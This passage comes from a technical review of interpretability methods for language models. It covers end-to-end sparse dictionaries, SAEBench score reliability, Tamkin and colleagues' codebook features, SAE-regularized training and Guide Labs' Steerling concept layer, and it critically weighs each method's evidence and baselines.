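and the last term acts like an adapter's correction. Host adapters can give each matrix a different correction, while the decoder has to give them all the same $M$. In Karvonen's comparison, that extra freedom brought no visible benefit. So for a single dictionary, most of what host adaptation achieves probably requires no change to the network. He spliced in only one dictionary at a time, however, and Chen and colleagues got their largest improvements with several.

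### Scores beyond the loss gap

A smaller loss gap doesn't guarantee more useful latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures and found that how well a dictionary balanced loss against sparsity did not reliably predict its other scores. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow latents together, did slightly worse on that trade-off but best on several other tests.

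Karvonen tested his own dictionaries on the same benchmark. The table shows the changes he reports after the short finish, and how full end-to-end dictionaries compared with ones trained on reconstruction. A dash means he did not single out a change.

| Measure | What it tests | Short finish, L1-trained | Short finish, TopK | Full end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a single latent detect a labeled concept? | Better | — | — |
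| RAVEL | Can changing latents alter one fact about a thing but not its other facts? | Better | Slightly worse | Worse |
| Feature absorption | Does a latent for "starts with S" miss some words because other latents cover them? | — | — | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | If a classifier of professions also relies on gender, does removing the gender latents correct it? | Worse | Slightly better | Worse |
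| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing the latents for one class harm only that class's classifier? | Worse | Slightly better | Worse |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove biology knowledge but leave other subjects intact? | — | Slightly worse | — |

In one RAVEL test, the experimenter copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

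Karvonen suggests that L1-trained dictionaries changed more because there was more to correct. Their initial reconstructions are worse, and the L1 penalty makes their activations too small.

The results for TopK dictionaries also depended on the experiment. SCR and TPP rose slightly when he tuned dictionaries from the SAEBench collection, but fell slightly when he trained dictionaries from scratch and then gave them the short finish.

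Noise may explain part of this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, which he had helped develop. With 50 latents removed, repeated TPP runs on the same dictionary with different random seeds averaged 0.094, and two single runs would need to differ by 0.083 to show a reliable difference. TPP scores also fell as dictionaries were trained longer, at least when the test removed 50 or more latents.

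SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones on artificial data for which Chanin knew the correct latents. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

RAVEL did better. Its main score varied so little between repeated runs that a difference of 0.004 was reliable, and it was one of seven scores out of 34 that could clearly distinguish real differences between similar dictionaries from training noise. But Chanin could not check RAVEL against known correct latents, because it requires a real language model. He did not audit feature absorption or unlearning.

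If SCR and TPP are excluded from Karvonen's results, the L1-trained dictionaries keep their gains on sparse probing and RAVEL and have no reported declines. The TopK dictionaries have no reported gains and still show a small decline on RAVEL. Full end-to-end dictionaries still do worse on RAVEL and absorption, so the evidence against them is two poor scores rather than four.

The remaining gains are also hard to interpret. RAVEL runs the host network on edited reconstructions, so L1-trained dictionaries may have improved on it simply because they reconstructed activations better. Sparse probing can also give high scores to dictionaries that have learned little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries with frozen random parts scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when the classifier could use five latents.

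### Worse latents or harder ones to score

The low RAVEL scores of the full end-to-end dictionaries are harder to dismiss, because these dictionaries had about the same loss as those with the short finish. Karvonen suggests that full end-to-end training may find fundamentally different latents that give similar predictions. The latents could also simply be worse, since a loss that includes the final output can reward latents that work well together even if individual latents don't represent anything in particular.

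They could also be closer to what the network uses. Karvonen points out that latents score better on current measures when they match distinct human concepts, whereas a network's variables may be more entangled. If Gemma represents a city's country and language partly together, a faithful latent could affect both and score lower on RAVEL.

This is possible, but the scores provide no evidence for it. A dictionary can get a low score because it is faithful to an entangled network or because it mixes up variables that the network keeps separate. Braun and colleagues' KL-only dictionaries learned different latents from one seed to the next, which makes it less likely that training on the output finds the network's own variables. But Karvonen's loss also includes reconstruction at the splice, so his dictionaries may be more stable.

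Karvonen's preferred explanation for the lower scores is that end-to-end training cannot shuffle stored activations from many texts, so each batch contains related activations from neighboring tokens.

Karvonen's own experiments give this explanation little support. In the comparison from scratch, all the dictionaries were trained on the same text in the same order, one passage of 1,024 tokens at a time. The reconstruction-trained dictionaries scored better even though their data wasn't shuffled either. He also ran the short finish on TopK dictionaries with 2 and then 32 passages per batch, and the benchmark scores hardly differed. Lack of shuffling could still do more harm over 500 million tokens of KL training than over 25 million, but he did not test larger batches in full end-to-end training.

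How much a low interpretability score matters depends on how well such scores predict usefulness. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind *Resa*) compared automated interpretability scores with steering performance across 90 dictionaries in three language models. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the dictionary with the higher interpretability score steered better in about 65% of pairs.

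The correlation was stronger among sparser dictionaries. It was 0.54 at about 50 active latents, 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at 160, although each figure comes from only 15 dictionaries. Most of Karvonen's dictionaries fall within this range, so interpretability scores may be a better guide for them than the overall correlation suggests.

Wang and colleagues also selected the latents that most changed the network's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 without any change to the dictionaries or the network, so choosing the right latents can matter a great deal. They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after this selection. But they compared interpretability with each dictionary's percentage improvement, and dictionaries that steered badly at first had more room to improve. Their result therefore doesn't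 show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents.

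## Fine-tuning a whole network with codebooks at every layer

In the experiments above, researchers trained either the dictionary or the network and froze the other. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) trained both together. They modified pretrained transformers by inserting a dictionary after every attention head, every MLP or both, then fine-tuned the whole system to predict the next token. The dictionaries stayed in place after training, so the finished network always runs on their output. This work came before Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionaries and used a more restrictive kind of dictionary.

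### Codes that are on or off

A codebook is a list of vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. For an activation $a$, the codebook computes the cosine similarity with each code $c_i$,

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

which depends on the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. The $k$ most similar codes form a set $S$, and the output is their plain sum:

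$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

This is a form of vector quantization, a technique from data compression that replaces a vector with entries from a fixed list. A code is either on or off, whereas a latent in an ordinary sparse dictionary can be weakly or strongly active. Tamkin and colleagues chose on-or-off codes partly because a network might "smuggle" important information through weak activations, which researchers tend to overlook.

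The codebooks sit just before the point where a head or an MLP adds its output to the residual stream, which stays continuous. In a model with codebooks only on attention, the MLPs still add ordinary vectors to the stream, so a full list of active codes leaves out the MLPs' contributions.

Choosing $k$ codes out of 10,000 can transmit at most $\log_2 \binom{10000}{k}$ bits, which is about 14 bits for one code and 91 for eight. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits. This fits Tamkin and colleagues' description, in a summary for the research organization FAR.AI, of a bottleneck that shrinks the information by a factor of more than 100. But that factor overstates the compression for the attention codebooks in their largest model. Each of these codebooks reads one head's output, which has 64 numbers and takes 1,024 bits, so eight codes compress it about elevenfold. At $k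 = 64$, the codebook can transmit about 554 bits, more than half of the original, and has as many active codes as the head has dimensions.

### Training through a discrete choice

Gradient descent has trouble with a codebook because a small change in $a$ usually leaves the same $k$ codes on top. The output then doesn't change at all, the derivative is zero, and the layers before the codebook get no training signal through it. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which takes the gradient at the codebook's output and uses it as the gradient at its input:

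$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat{a}}$$

Keras' *Vector-Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, a programming tutorial, does this in one line of code, equivalent to

$$\hat{a} = a + \text{sg}(q - a)$$

where $q$ is the quantized vector and sg, for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat what is inside as a constant when it computes gradients. On the forward pass, the two copies of $a$ cancel and leave $q$. On the backward pass, only the first $a$ has a derivative.

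Tamkin and colleagues also send the gradient only to the codes that were on. A code that never comes on therefore never improves, and many codes end up unused. In one of their networks, the first MLP's codebook used 11 of its 10,000 codes. But starting with fewer codes gave worse accuracy.

The full loss adds a reconstruction term to the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \, \text{MSE}(\hat{a}, \text{sg}(a))$$

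with $\lambda = 1$. The term is there because cosine similarity ignores length, so codes can grow during training without affecting which ones come on, and this makes training unstable. The stop-gradient makes the pull one-sided. The codes move toward the activations, but this term does not move the activations toward the codes. The Keras example has a second term, the commitment loss, that does pull the activations toward the codes. Tamkin and colleagues leave it out, and found the stop-gradient important for preserving the network's abilities.

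The network still changes, because the next-token loss updates its weights while the codebooks are in place. No term in the loss compares the network with the original. Chen and colleagues trained their adapters to match the original network's predictions, whereas here the predictions are scored only against the text. Even the reconstruction term compares the codes with the network's current activations. The loss therefore permits any internal reorganization that improves prediction.

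### A task with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether the codes correspond to variables the network needs by building a task whose variables they knew. They generated sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states, each of which leads with equal probability to one of 10 randomly chosen states. Each state has a two-digit name, and the network reads one digit at a time, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The network must work out the current state from its digits, then predict the digits of a state that may follow it. The transformer had four layers and a width of 128.

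They examined a version with codebooks on both attention and MLPs and one active code in each. In the last three MLPs, they found codes that came on at the second digit of a particular state. Code 2543 in one layer, for example, came on at the 0 of state 40. Other codes came on at a particular digit after a particular state, and there are 686 such combinations. A layer with 128 neurons could not have a separate neuron for each of these combinations, let alone for all 786 features.

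Tamkin and colleagues then used each state code as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations that were correct. They compared each code with the most precise neuron, setting each neuron's threshold so that it detected the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the best neurons 70.5%.

They also tested whether the codes have a causal role. During a run, they replaced the active code with one belonging to another state and measured how far the network's predictions were from those for the new state. On average over 500 random transitions, replacing the state codes in the MLPs moved the predictions almost all the way to those for the new state. Replacing the codes for a state plus a digit moved them even closer. Replacing the codes in a single MLP, or all the attention codes, had a much smaller effect,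 so the network apparently stores the state in several MLPs.

This is strong evidence that the codes do what their labels suggest in the network that Tamkin and colleagues examined. But that network performed much worse than the original. They had each network generate sequences and counted how many of the transitions were valid:

| Codebooks | Active codes per codebook | Loss (nats) | Valid transitions |
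|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 1.180 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLPs (the network examined) | 1 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

The loss makes the damage look small because most of the loss is unavoidable. The next state is random, so even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.15 nats per token. The share of valid transitions is a clearer measure of the damage. More than a third of the examined network's transitions were to states that could not follow, although this is still far better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

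With MLP codebooks, the network performed close to the original only with 128 active codes, equal to the network's width. The version with the cleanest codes may have had trouble because it could use only one code per codebook. Tamkin and colleagues found that several states often share a code in the later layers, particularly when similar digits follow them. The last MLP used only 247 codes, too few to distinguish the 686 combinations. The residual stream can carry the missing distinctions past the codebooks, so sharing may not fully explain the trouble. The clean account of how states map to codes applies to a network that had partly lost the machine's rules, and it might not hold for one that kept them.

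### The right baseline

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues used two models. One was a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. The other was the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles.

Codebooks raised the small model's loss compared with fine-tuning alone. Before fine-tuning, the model's loss on the stories was 1.82 nats. Fine-tuning without codebooks lowered it by 0.25 nats, to 1.57. Fine-tuning with attention codebooks and eight active codes in each lowered it only to 1.66, which is better than the original model but 0.09 nats worse than fine-tuning without codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues included the model fine-tuned without codebooks in case their data differed in small ways from the original training data, for instance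 in padding.

We call a network given the same extra training but no dictionary a sham control. The term comes from surgery, where a comparison group may undergo an incision without the operation. Without this control, we could mistake a benefit of the extra training for a benefit of the codebooks. But Tamkin and colleagues used it only to compare loss and accuracy. They did not compare the internal activations of the fine-tuned networks with those of the original, which could have shown how much the extra training alone reorganizes the network.

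The larger model was also fine-tuned without codebooks, and so was a smaller model from the same family:

| Model, fine-tuned on WikiText-103 | Loss (nats) | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention, $k=64$ | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, MLPs in 16 chunks, $k=64$ in each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
| 410M, attention, $k=8$ | 2.74 | 46.68% |
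| 410M, MLPs, $k=100$ | 3.03 | 42.47% |

With eight active codes per head, the loss gap is 0.33 nats, or about 28% less probability for the correct token on a typical prediction. The network then predicts about as well as one with 160 million parameters. At $k = 64$ the gap shrinks to 0.14 nats, but the bottleneck is no longer very tight. The bottleneck is also not very tight in the version that splits each MLP's output into 16 chunks, because 64 codes in each chunk add up to 1,024, the width of the model.

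According to the FAR.AI summary, accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. The eight-code model fits that figure only if the drop is measured in percentage points, since it lost 3.8 points, or 7.6% of its original accuracy. The ungrouped MLP version lost 8 points. The codebooks also slow the network down. The 410M model generated tokens at about half its normal speed with a fast search library, and at less than a third without it.

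### Reading and steering the codes

Tamkin and colleagues found codes in the 410M model for months of the year, names starting with B, and years in the 2000s. Some codes activated near the word for a concept instead of on it. In the TinyStories model, a code for fighting activated on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", perhaps because attention can later retrieve the information from a nearby token.

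They also wrote simple text-matching rules for some of these concepts to score how well codes and neurons detected them. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than the neurons', but the comparison favors the codes because the researchers picked codes that looked interpretable and then wrote rules to fit them. They concede this and tried to offset it by searching every neuron in the network for the best competitor. The high scores are also weak evidence about the remaining codes. Stanford AI Lab's *codebook features*, a blog post about the work, acknowledges that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

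To steer the models, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in a passage and seemed to track its topic, then switched them on while the model generated new text. In the TinyStories model, replacing one code per codebook with a dragon code raised the share of stories that mentioned dragons from 2.5% to 65%. In the WikiText model, replacing all eight codes in a codebook with copies of a football code raised mentions of football from 7.5% to 95%. The topic often appeared many words later, where it fit the text.

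The check was crude because it counted any text containing "game" as being about video games. The codebook also never produces a sum of eight copies of one code on its own, because it always picks eight different codes. This doesn't matter much if the goal is to control the output, but replacing a single code gives better evidence of how the network normally settles on a topic.

### What happened when the network stayed frozen

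If the codes captured variables that the pretrained network already used, it should be possible to learn them without changing the network. Tamkin and colleagues tried this in two ways, once with the next-token loss and once with reconstruction alone. They also trained everything together from random weights. All of these models had codebooks on attention only:

| Training | TinyStories accuracy | Valid state transitions | WikiText-103 accuracy |
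|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network and codebooks | 57.91% | 96.39% | 46.16% |
| Codebooks only, next-token loss | 47.08% | 58.48% | 31.22% |
| Codebooks only, reconstruction | 51.73% | 43.44% | 28.35% |
| Network and codebooks, from random weights | 55.67% | 52.35% | 38.53% |

The frozen networks did much worse on all three tasks. The most likely explanation is that the original heads did not produce outputs close to sums of a few fixed vectors, and that fine-tuning changed the network until they did or until later layers could use the sums. If so, the codes describe a network reorganized around them, and a researcher could not assume that a code for months, for example, matches a variable in the original Pythia.

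The experiment is weaker evidence than the large differences suggest. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune the settings thoroughly for each variant, and one result looks like a training problem. On TinyStories, codebooks trained directly on next-token prediction did worse at it than codebooks trained only on reconstruction, which should not happen if the optimizer is working well.

The number of codebooks could also explain some of the failure. The 410M model has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so with one codebook per head it uses 384 codebooks at once. Chen and colleagues raised a network's loss to 7.83 nats with only seven ordinary dictionaries. A single codebook might do far less damage to a frozen network, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report that test.

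The codes also don't record how strongly a feature is present. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared on/off dictionaries with ordinary ones on frozen language models, mainly one with 135 million parameters. For both sparse dictionaries and transcoders, forcing activations to be 0 or 1 increased the loss gap. So part of what frozen codebooks miss may be feature strength, which an ordinary dictionary could have recorded without any change to the network.

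Quirke and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the argument that on/off codes prevent smuggling. The average latent became easier to interpret, but the on/off transcoders had more latents that were active very often and made no sense. One was active on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10%. When they weighted the interpretability scores by how often each latent was active, the on/off versions did slightly worse. They suspect that the information weak activations used to carry had moved into these frequent latents. A network trained along with its codebooks could avoid the problem by reorganizing, but it could also learn to encode information in combinations of codes, which would be harder to notice.

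Training from random weights did worse in every case than starting from the pretrained network, and far worse on the finite-state machine, so fine-tuning evidently built on what the network had already learned. The finished network is therefore partly the original and partly new. Running it without the codebooks might have helped to show how much of the original remained, but Tamkin and colleagues report no such test.

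### Refactoring a network

Tamkin and colleagues present their method as a way to refactor a network rather than to explain the original. Programmers refactor a program by rewriting it so that it is easier to understand and change but still does the same thing. Everyone then uses the new version, so the old one no longer matters. Among the method's tradeoffs, they list that "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one".

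If people use the modified network itself, its differences from the original are not a defect. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' adapted networks, but the argument fits codebooks better because Tamkin and colleagues designed the bottleneck to stay in the network. The biological equivalent would be an engineered cell line intended for use in its own right, which biologists would judge by whether it does its job and whether its parts are easy to control.

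By that standard, performance matters more than resemblance. The finite-state network with the cleanest codes broke a third of the rules it used to follow, which a programmer would not accept from a refactored program. The eight-code language model is a better case because its text is still fluent, but it loses 0.33 nats and half its speed, and its codes are only partly interpretable.

### Later attempts to make pretrained networks readable

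Much of the later work tries to reduce this drawback. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) builds directly on codebooks but criticizes them for altering the transformer's architecture and slowing it down. It proposes a way to get sparse activity while keeping the original structure. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) object to the memory needed to store a wide codebook at every layer, and compute the directions when they need them. They train their networks from scratch, as do several other recent projects. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, still describe the behavior of codebooks in larger models as an open question.

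The closest successor in aim has no dictionary at all. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned pretrained models so that their attention heads link far fewer pairs of tokens. Each possible link, or edge, gets a gate that is open or closed, and training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the next-token loss:

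$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}[|A_l|] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \le \tau$$

Here $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable loss. Training increases the pressure toward sparsity while the loss is below $\tau$ and reduces it when the loss is above $\tau$. Draye and colleagues therefore set a limit on the loss first, whereas Tamkin and colleagues fixed the number of codes and then measured the effect on the loss.

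They set the limit at 3.50 nats for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and at 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 nats of their limits, with 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention edges still active. The gaps from the original losses are much smaller than those of the codebook models, and OLMo is about 17 times the size of the largest codebook model. However, they compared the results with the pretrained models, without a sham control. The missing control matters less for OLMo than it did for the TinyStories model, because they fine-tuned OLMo on the dataset it had already learned from.

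Draye and colleagues also added a KL term, absent from the codebook loss, that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's, but they wanted the mechanism to change. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the text, 61 attention heads accounted for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 9 in the sparse version. Those nine heads explain well how the sparse model copies, but they don't show that the other 52 were idle in the original.

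## Training from scratch with a dictionary present

When a dictionary is part of training from the first step, there is no original network for it to distort. The natural comparison is with a twin network with the same architecture, data and amount of training but no dictionary.

Comparing the network with a twin trained without the dictionary can show how much the dictionary reduces performance and whether it makes the activations easier to decompose, but not which computations it changed. Two networks that start from different random weights end up different even without a dictionary. Starting both from the same weights helps little, since the dictionary's extra losses make them diverge from the first step. A fair comparison also needs several pairs, because the differences within a single pair may come from the random starting weights.

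### Dictionary losses in a small Shakespeare model

Lai and Heimersheim (2024), in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, trained a very small GPT-2-style network to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. It had four layers and a width of 64. They attached a dictionary before the first block and after every block, five in all, and trained the network and the dictionaries together on the loss

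$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\lambda_i \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec},i}}{\lVert X_i \rVert} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse},i}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec},i}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse},i}$ are the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty of the $i$-th dictionary, and $\lVert X_i \rVert$ is the length of the activations it reads. The dictionaries only add terms to the loss. Their reconstructions don't replace anything in the forward pass, so the network can run without them after training.

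The gradient of the dictionary losses also reaches the network's weights, so the network can lower the loss by producing activations that a few latents reconstruct well. Lai and Heimersheim wanted this effect, which Tamkin and colleagues had blocked in their codebook models with a stop-gradient.

The network could also lower the loss by shrinking its activations, which wouldn't make them any easier to decompose. Halving their length would cut the usual squared reconstruction error to a quarter and an L1 penalty to a half. The predictions would hardly get worse, because each block normalizes its input. Lai and Heimersheim divide the reconstruction error by $\lVert X_i \rVert$ to prevent this shrinkage. In principle, the division only weakens the incentive, because a squared error divided by the length still halves when the activations do. But shrinkage alone can't explain their results, since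 they compared networks on L0, which is a count, and on the loss gap, which depends only on predictions.

After training, they discarded the five dictionaries and trained new ones on the finished network and on a twin that had trained for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, without the dictionary losses. Across ten pairs, the regularized networks had smaller average loss gaps at every layer when about 50 latents were active. The result was weakest at layer 3, where regularization usually gave better dictionaries than the twin's but occasionally gave worse ones. The regularized networks also tended to do better when dictionaries were spliced in at every layer at once, which matters for circuit tracing.

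The regularized networks also had a slightly lower cross-entropy loss than their twins, which is odd because an extra penalty normally makes prediction worse. Lai and Heimersheim suspect overfitting. The Shakespeare corpus is small, the networks went through it several times, and the penalty may have reduced how much of it they memorized.

This makes the smaller loss gaps harder to interpret. An overfitted network's activations on new text may be hard to reconstruct. If so, weight decay or any other protection against overfitting might also have narrowed the gaps. A third group of networks with such protection but no dictionaries would separate the two explanations. The result may also not apply to large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times.

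Training time is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimate that their adapters are about ten million times faster than methods of this kind, presumably because the adapters start from a trained network. Lai and Heimersheim don't expect their method to become popular except for building models that are as interpretable as possible.

### Fresh dictionaries and co-trained ones

A commenter on the post asked why the original dictionaries had been thrown away, and whether it was because a dictionary that had developed along with the network would seem more interpretable than it really was. Lai replied that the originals were quite good and that later experiments were using them. The new dictionaries were meant to show that the method had changed the network's weights.

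That reply doesn't settle the reader's worry, but the experiment partly does. A network and its dictionary could adapt to each other so closely that the dictionary scores well only because of the match. A fresh dictionary starts from random weights and has never influenced the network, so it can do well only if the activations themselves are easy to decompose. The smaller loss gaps therefore show a real difference between the regularized networks and their twins. If Lai and Heimersheim had scored only the co-trained dictionaries, the same numbers would have been much weaker evidence.

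Training a fresh dictionary doesn't show whether the sparser structure is also more meaningful. The training target was about ten active latents per character, and a network under that pressure could merge several concepts into one direction. A new dictionary would find the merged direction as easily as the old one did. Lai and Heimersheim raise this possibility and say they saw no sign of it in the latents they worked with. That is an informal impression of a tiny model, and a blind comparison of latents from both twins would be more convincing.

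### A concept layer that stays in the network

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, keeps its dictionary in the network permanently, as Tamkin and colleagues did with their codebooks. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced an 8-billion-parameter language model with a concept layer just before the output. The figures for Steerling below are the company's own.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's reasons for this design. Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it does not push a network to organize its activations into meaningful parts. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, may detect a concept the network never uses. A sparse dictionary may reconstruct an activation from latents that play no part in the computation. Even a correct explanation may hold for only one network,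 since two networks with nearly the same accuracy can yield contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Madsen and colleagues conclude that explanations are unreliable unless the network has been trained to support them. They fix a list of concepts in advance and train the network to use it.

This argument shows that post-hoc explanations need testing, but not that they all fail. Madsen and colleagues concede that each method can succeed in principle. A researcher can test an explanation by changing a latent in a frozen network and checking whether the output changes as expected, as Marks and colleagues did with subject–verb agreement. A network with built-in concepts needs the same kind of test. The shared list gives different training runs the same vocabulary, but two networks could still use a concept of the same name differently.

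Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, where most language models predict one token after another. After its 32 layers, the concept layer reads the last activation $h$, which has 4,096 numbers, and computes two sets of latents:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h))$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are small networks, and $\sigma$ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1. The list $k$ has 33,732 entries, one for each known concept, and each of these had a name before training began. The list $u$ has 101,196 entries for discovered concepts, which the network forms for itself. Every concept has a learned direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the layer adds them up:

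$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

So $f$ and $g$ act as an encoder, the directions form the decoder, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is the error term. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token.

The names come from the company's labeling system, Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the system grouped about 14 million distinct tags into concepts. A trained annotator then labeled the rest of the text. The labels show which concepts appear in a passage, but not which tokens they appear on.

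### Why each logit splits exactly

The output layer gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. It computes the logit of token $y$ by multiplying the activation by a fixed row of weights, $W_y$. This step is linear, so the logit of a sum is the sum of the logits:

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

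Each concept's contribution is its activation multiplied by how well its direction matches the token. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contribute most to part of the answer.

The three parts always add up to $h$ because $\varepsilon$ contains whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer therefore receives the same activation it would have received without the concept layer, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. Adding the error term back makes any dictionary exact in this way, so exactness is no evidence that the concepts matter. Whether they matter depends on how much $\varepsilon$ carries and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

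The split also covers only the last step. The 32 layers that produce $h$ are as dense as those of any other transformer. If a concept for tenancy law is active, the split shows its effect on the next word but not how the network activated it. The company can also rank the words of the prompt by their influence, which narrows the question but leaves the computation in between unexplained. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

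### How training fills the concept layer

During pretraining, Steerling minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the loss on the masked tokens. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the Atlas labels. Because a label covers a whole passage, the loss uses the probability that concept $c$ appears on at least one of its tokens,

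$$1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the concept's activation on token $t$. The network is free to decide where in the passage the concept is active.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the labeled ones leave out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat{u} - (h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is what $\hat{k}$ would be if the concept activations matched the labels. The independence loss penalizes correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the discovered concepts don't duplicate the known ones. The gradients of these last two losses stop at the part of the concept layer that produces $\hat{u}$. In pretraining, only the prediction and concept losses shape the 32 layers below.

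A known concept can still carry information beyond what its name describes. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a sports concept that also encodes gender. Their main defense is teacher forcing, which replaces the predicted known concepts with the labeled ones on some training steps. They tested it on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. In one run, the share of steps with teacher forcing fell to half and stayed there, and in another it fell to zero.

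The two models predicted equally well. But when a language model rated how well the concepts' directions matched their names, on a scale from 1 to 5, the model that kept using the labels scored about 3.7 and the other scored 2.6. So a network with named concepts in its output layer can predict just as well even if the names fit badly. Steerling itself scored 3.77, even though the company phased out teacher forcing in the last stage of training.

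### How much runs through the residual

The company also applies dropout to the residual during training, randomly removing it at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the network learns not to depend on it. To measure the result, it compares the sizes of the three contributions to each logit. With $\ell_k$ for the part that comes from the known concepts, $\ell_u$ for the part from the discovered ones and $\ell_\varepsilon$ for the part from the residual, the measure is

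$$\text{concept share} = \frac{|\ell_k| + |\ell_u|}{|\ell_k| + |\ell_u| + |\ell_\varepsilon|}$$

Madsen and colleagues report an average of 87.6% for the finished base model, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

This is weak evidence about the named concepts, because the formula also counts the discovered ones, which are trained to fit whatever the labels miss. If the discovered concepts copied $h$, the concept share would be 100% even if the named concepts contributed nothing. The absolute values can also hide contributions that cancel. Suppose the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 10, and the residual adds 2. The concept share is 20/22, or 91%, even though the logit is 2, the same as the residual's contribution.

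Removing the residual is a better test, since it amounts to splicing in the dictionary without the error term. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the finished model can work without the residual. A loss gap in nats would be more sensitive, because many answers can change while benchmark scores stay similar.

Training without a residual from the start went much worse. In another trial with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy leveled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a text. The model with a residual scored 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model without a residual lost nearly half the improvement over chance. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual.

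An earlier version of the design had no residual, and Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) reported in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* that it nearly matched ordinary models. The results may conflict because the later design stores the directions of the discovered concepts in compressed form. This confines $\hat{u}$ to 256 dimensions, out of 2,304 in the smaller model, so the residual has to carry more. In a trial of the compression, the concept share was about 90% without it and 80% with it.

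### What the twins show

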